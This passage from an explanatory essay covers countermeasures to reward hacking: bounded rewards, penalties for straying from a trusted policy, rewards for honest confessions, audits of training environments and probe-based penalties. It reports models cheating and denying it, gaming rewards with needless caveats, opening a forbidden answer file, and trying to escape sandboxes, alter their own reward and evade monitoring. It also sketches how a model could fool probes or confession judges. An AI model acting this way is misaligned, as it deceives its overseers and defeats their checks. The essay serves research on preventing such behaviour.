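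Real improvements to a very good answer also barely increase a bounded reward, while the first trick in an ordinary answer still increases it noticeably. Training can undo the effect of the bound, because GRPO would normalise a pair of scores of 0.982 and 0.993 to −1 and +1. A designer who bounds a reward needs to check whether a later step rescales it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who already has an acceptable policy, such as ordinary human driving, can penalise an agent for moving too far from it. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and colleagues, takes this approach, which fits its definition of hacking as doing worse than a trusted policy by optimising a correlated proxy.

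A short derivation shows why distance matters. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the situations that the trusted policy produces, and call their correlation $\rho$. The proxy then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = \rho\,R_{\text{true}} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Z$$

Here $Z$ is whatever the proxy measures that has nothing to do with the true reward. An agent can raise the proxy by doing better or by raising $Z$. How far it can raise $Z$ depends on how differently it behaves. Let $\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of time that the trusted policy spends in situation $x$, counting the action it takes there, and let $\mu(x)$ be the agent's share. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

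$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \mu_{\text{ref}}(x)\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1\right)^2$$

and the average of $Z$ can't rise above $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It follows that

$$\text{average true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{average proxy reward} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 1.44, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.25. A penalty on $\chi^2$ therefore protects the true reward without measuring it during training.

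Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in the states an agent visits, whereas ethics shaping and the virtue prior compare the probabilities of actions. Suppose a trusted robot passes a side room at the start of each 100-step shift. It goes in 1 percent of the time and then stays for the rest of the shift. A new robot goes in 99 percent of the time and otherwise behaves identically. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choices at the door is about 4.5, but it averages only 0.045 per step over the shift because they differ at a single step. Yet the robots are usually in different places, and the chi-squared divergence between the states they visit is about 97. Comparing actions can also make the opposite error, penalising a robot for differences that don't affect where it ends up.

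This penalty could help in cases like the car that stopped on the highway ramp. Human drivers almost never wait on a ramp indefinitely, so an agent that did would spend most of its time in a situation the trusted policy hardly ever produces, and the penalty would be large.

The penalty also keeps the agent from becoming much better than the trusted policy. If human drivers rarely let others merge, the penalty discourages the agent from doing it more often. The designer has to estimate how often each policy visits each situation, which is much harder than comparing the probabilities of a few actions. The guarantee depends on a correlation between the proxy and the true reward, so the designer has to measure the true reward at least once, under the trusted policy.

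### Rewarding an honest report

Another approach is to assume that some gaming will happen and try to make it visible. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI gives a language model one reward for the task and a separate one for reporting honestly on what it did.

Separating the honesty reward from the task reward matters because a model could otherwise lose reward by admitting that it cheated. Suppose a model has cheated on a task and would earn 1 for it. A judge then awards 1 for an honest report. It catches a false report 70 percent of the time and awards it 0, but otherwise awards it 1 as well. If the model loses its task reward by admitting the cheating, an honest report leaves it with 1 in total, while a denial earns $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$ on average. If the task reward doesn't depend on the report, honesty earns 2 and denial still earns 1.3. Honesty then earns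 more on average whenever the judge has any chance of catching a lie.

Because the model keeps its reward for cheating, this training does not by itself reduce the cheating. A designer who uses the reports to cut the task reward gives the model a reason to lie again. Using them to find and repair faulty tasks is safer.

Models don't reliably volunteer such reports. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Anthropic has tried training a separate add-on to make a language model report behaviour it picked up in fine-tuning. These "introspection adapters" also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways (*Alignment Science Blog*, April 2026).

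A reward meant to encourage honesty can also be gamed, as happened when Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that the model learned to pile up warnings and caveats because these raised its score. It also wrote comments to a reviewer in tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

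The same could happen to a reward for confessions. If a judge checks only whether a report leaves anything out, a model can earn full marks by confessing to every fault it can think of, and a reader can no longer tell which confessions matter. The designer could instead ask for a probability $p$ that the model broke a rule and pay

$$-(p - x)^2$$

where $x$ is 1 if a later check finds a violation and 0 if it doesn't. A model that puts the chance at 10 percent loses 0.09 on average by reporting 0.1, and 0.9 by confessing outright. This removes the incentive to confess to everything, but it requires somebody to find out what really happened in a sample of cases, and a model can still gain by misleading that person.

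### Repairing the training tasks

Sometimes the reward formula is sound but the tasks that supply the scores are faulty. In August 2026, Anthropic described how it had repaired this kind of fault. By the spring, the company was creating training environments for Claude faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped changing them for about a month and reviewed them all. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), more than 10 percent had problems such as exploitable rewards, broken tasks or wrong settings. Xataka adds that human reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings as false alarms, so automatic detection would not have been enough even where it worked.

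To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained the model described earlier on 80 real environments that allowed reward hacking. ITmedia reports that in simulations the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems, change its own reward function and avoid monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models misbehaved to a similar degree. The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the faulty tasks caused the change. It doesn't show how much harm a collection with 10 percent faulty tasks would do, because Anthropic chose these 80 for their faults.

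*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewording the training prompt. This can limit how far bad behavior spreads, but it leaves the faulty tasks in place.

In November 2026, the startup Goodfire presented a way to penalise cheating without first finding every faulty task. Harry Booth (2026) covered the work for TIME in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*. A *probe* is a small model trained to recognise the pattern of activity inside a language model that goes with a concept such as reward hacking. Goodfire uses the probe's output as part of the reward. In one test, researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary training, the models learned to open it almost every time.

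Goodfire says its method sharply reduces cheating and can make models less likely to tell users what they want to hear. Booth notes that the company has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. The probe's output is a proxy, so a model trained hard enough against it could learn to cheat in a way the probe doesn't recognise, and the designer would lose a useful detector. One precaution would be to keep a second probe out of training and use it only for testing.

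### When the term measures the wrong thing

None of these repairs helps if the reward leaves out a harm that matters. Suppose the hospital robot loses points only when its contact sensor registers a collision, and it has learned that patients jump out of the way if it drives straight at them. It can then deliver quickly without touching anyone or losing points, even though it frightens the patients.

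If the designer scores hand-written policies with the same contact sensor, charging at patients scores as harmless. The training log shows deliveries rising and contacts falling. A cap or a gate changes how much the contact penalty counts, but not what the sensor detects. A penalty for deviating from a trusted policy would restrain the robot if that policy was gentle, though the reward would still encourage charging. The robot could truthfully report zero contacts if asked.

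Rebuilding the reward terms from outcomes could help, but only if someone thought to include fright among the outcomes. The designer has to discover the fault by watching the patients or asking them, and then find a way to measure what they report. That measure is a new proxy and has to go through all the same tests.
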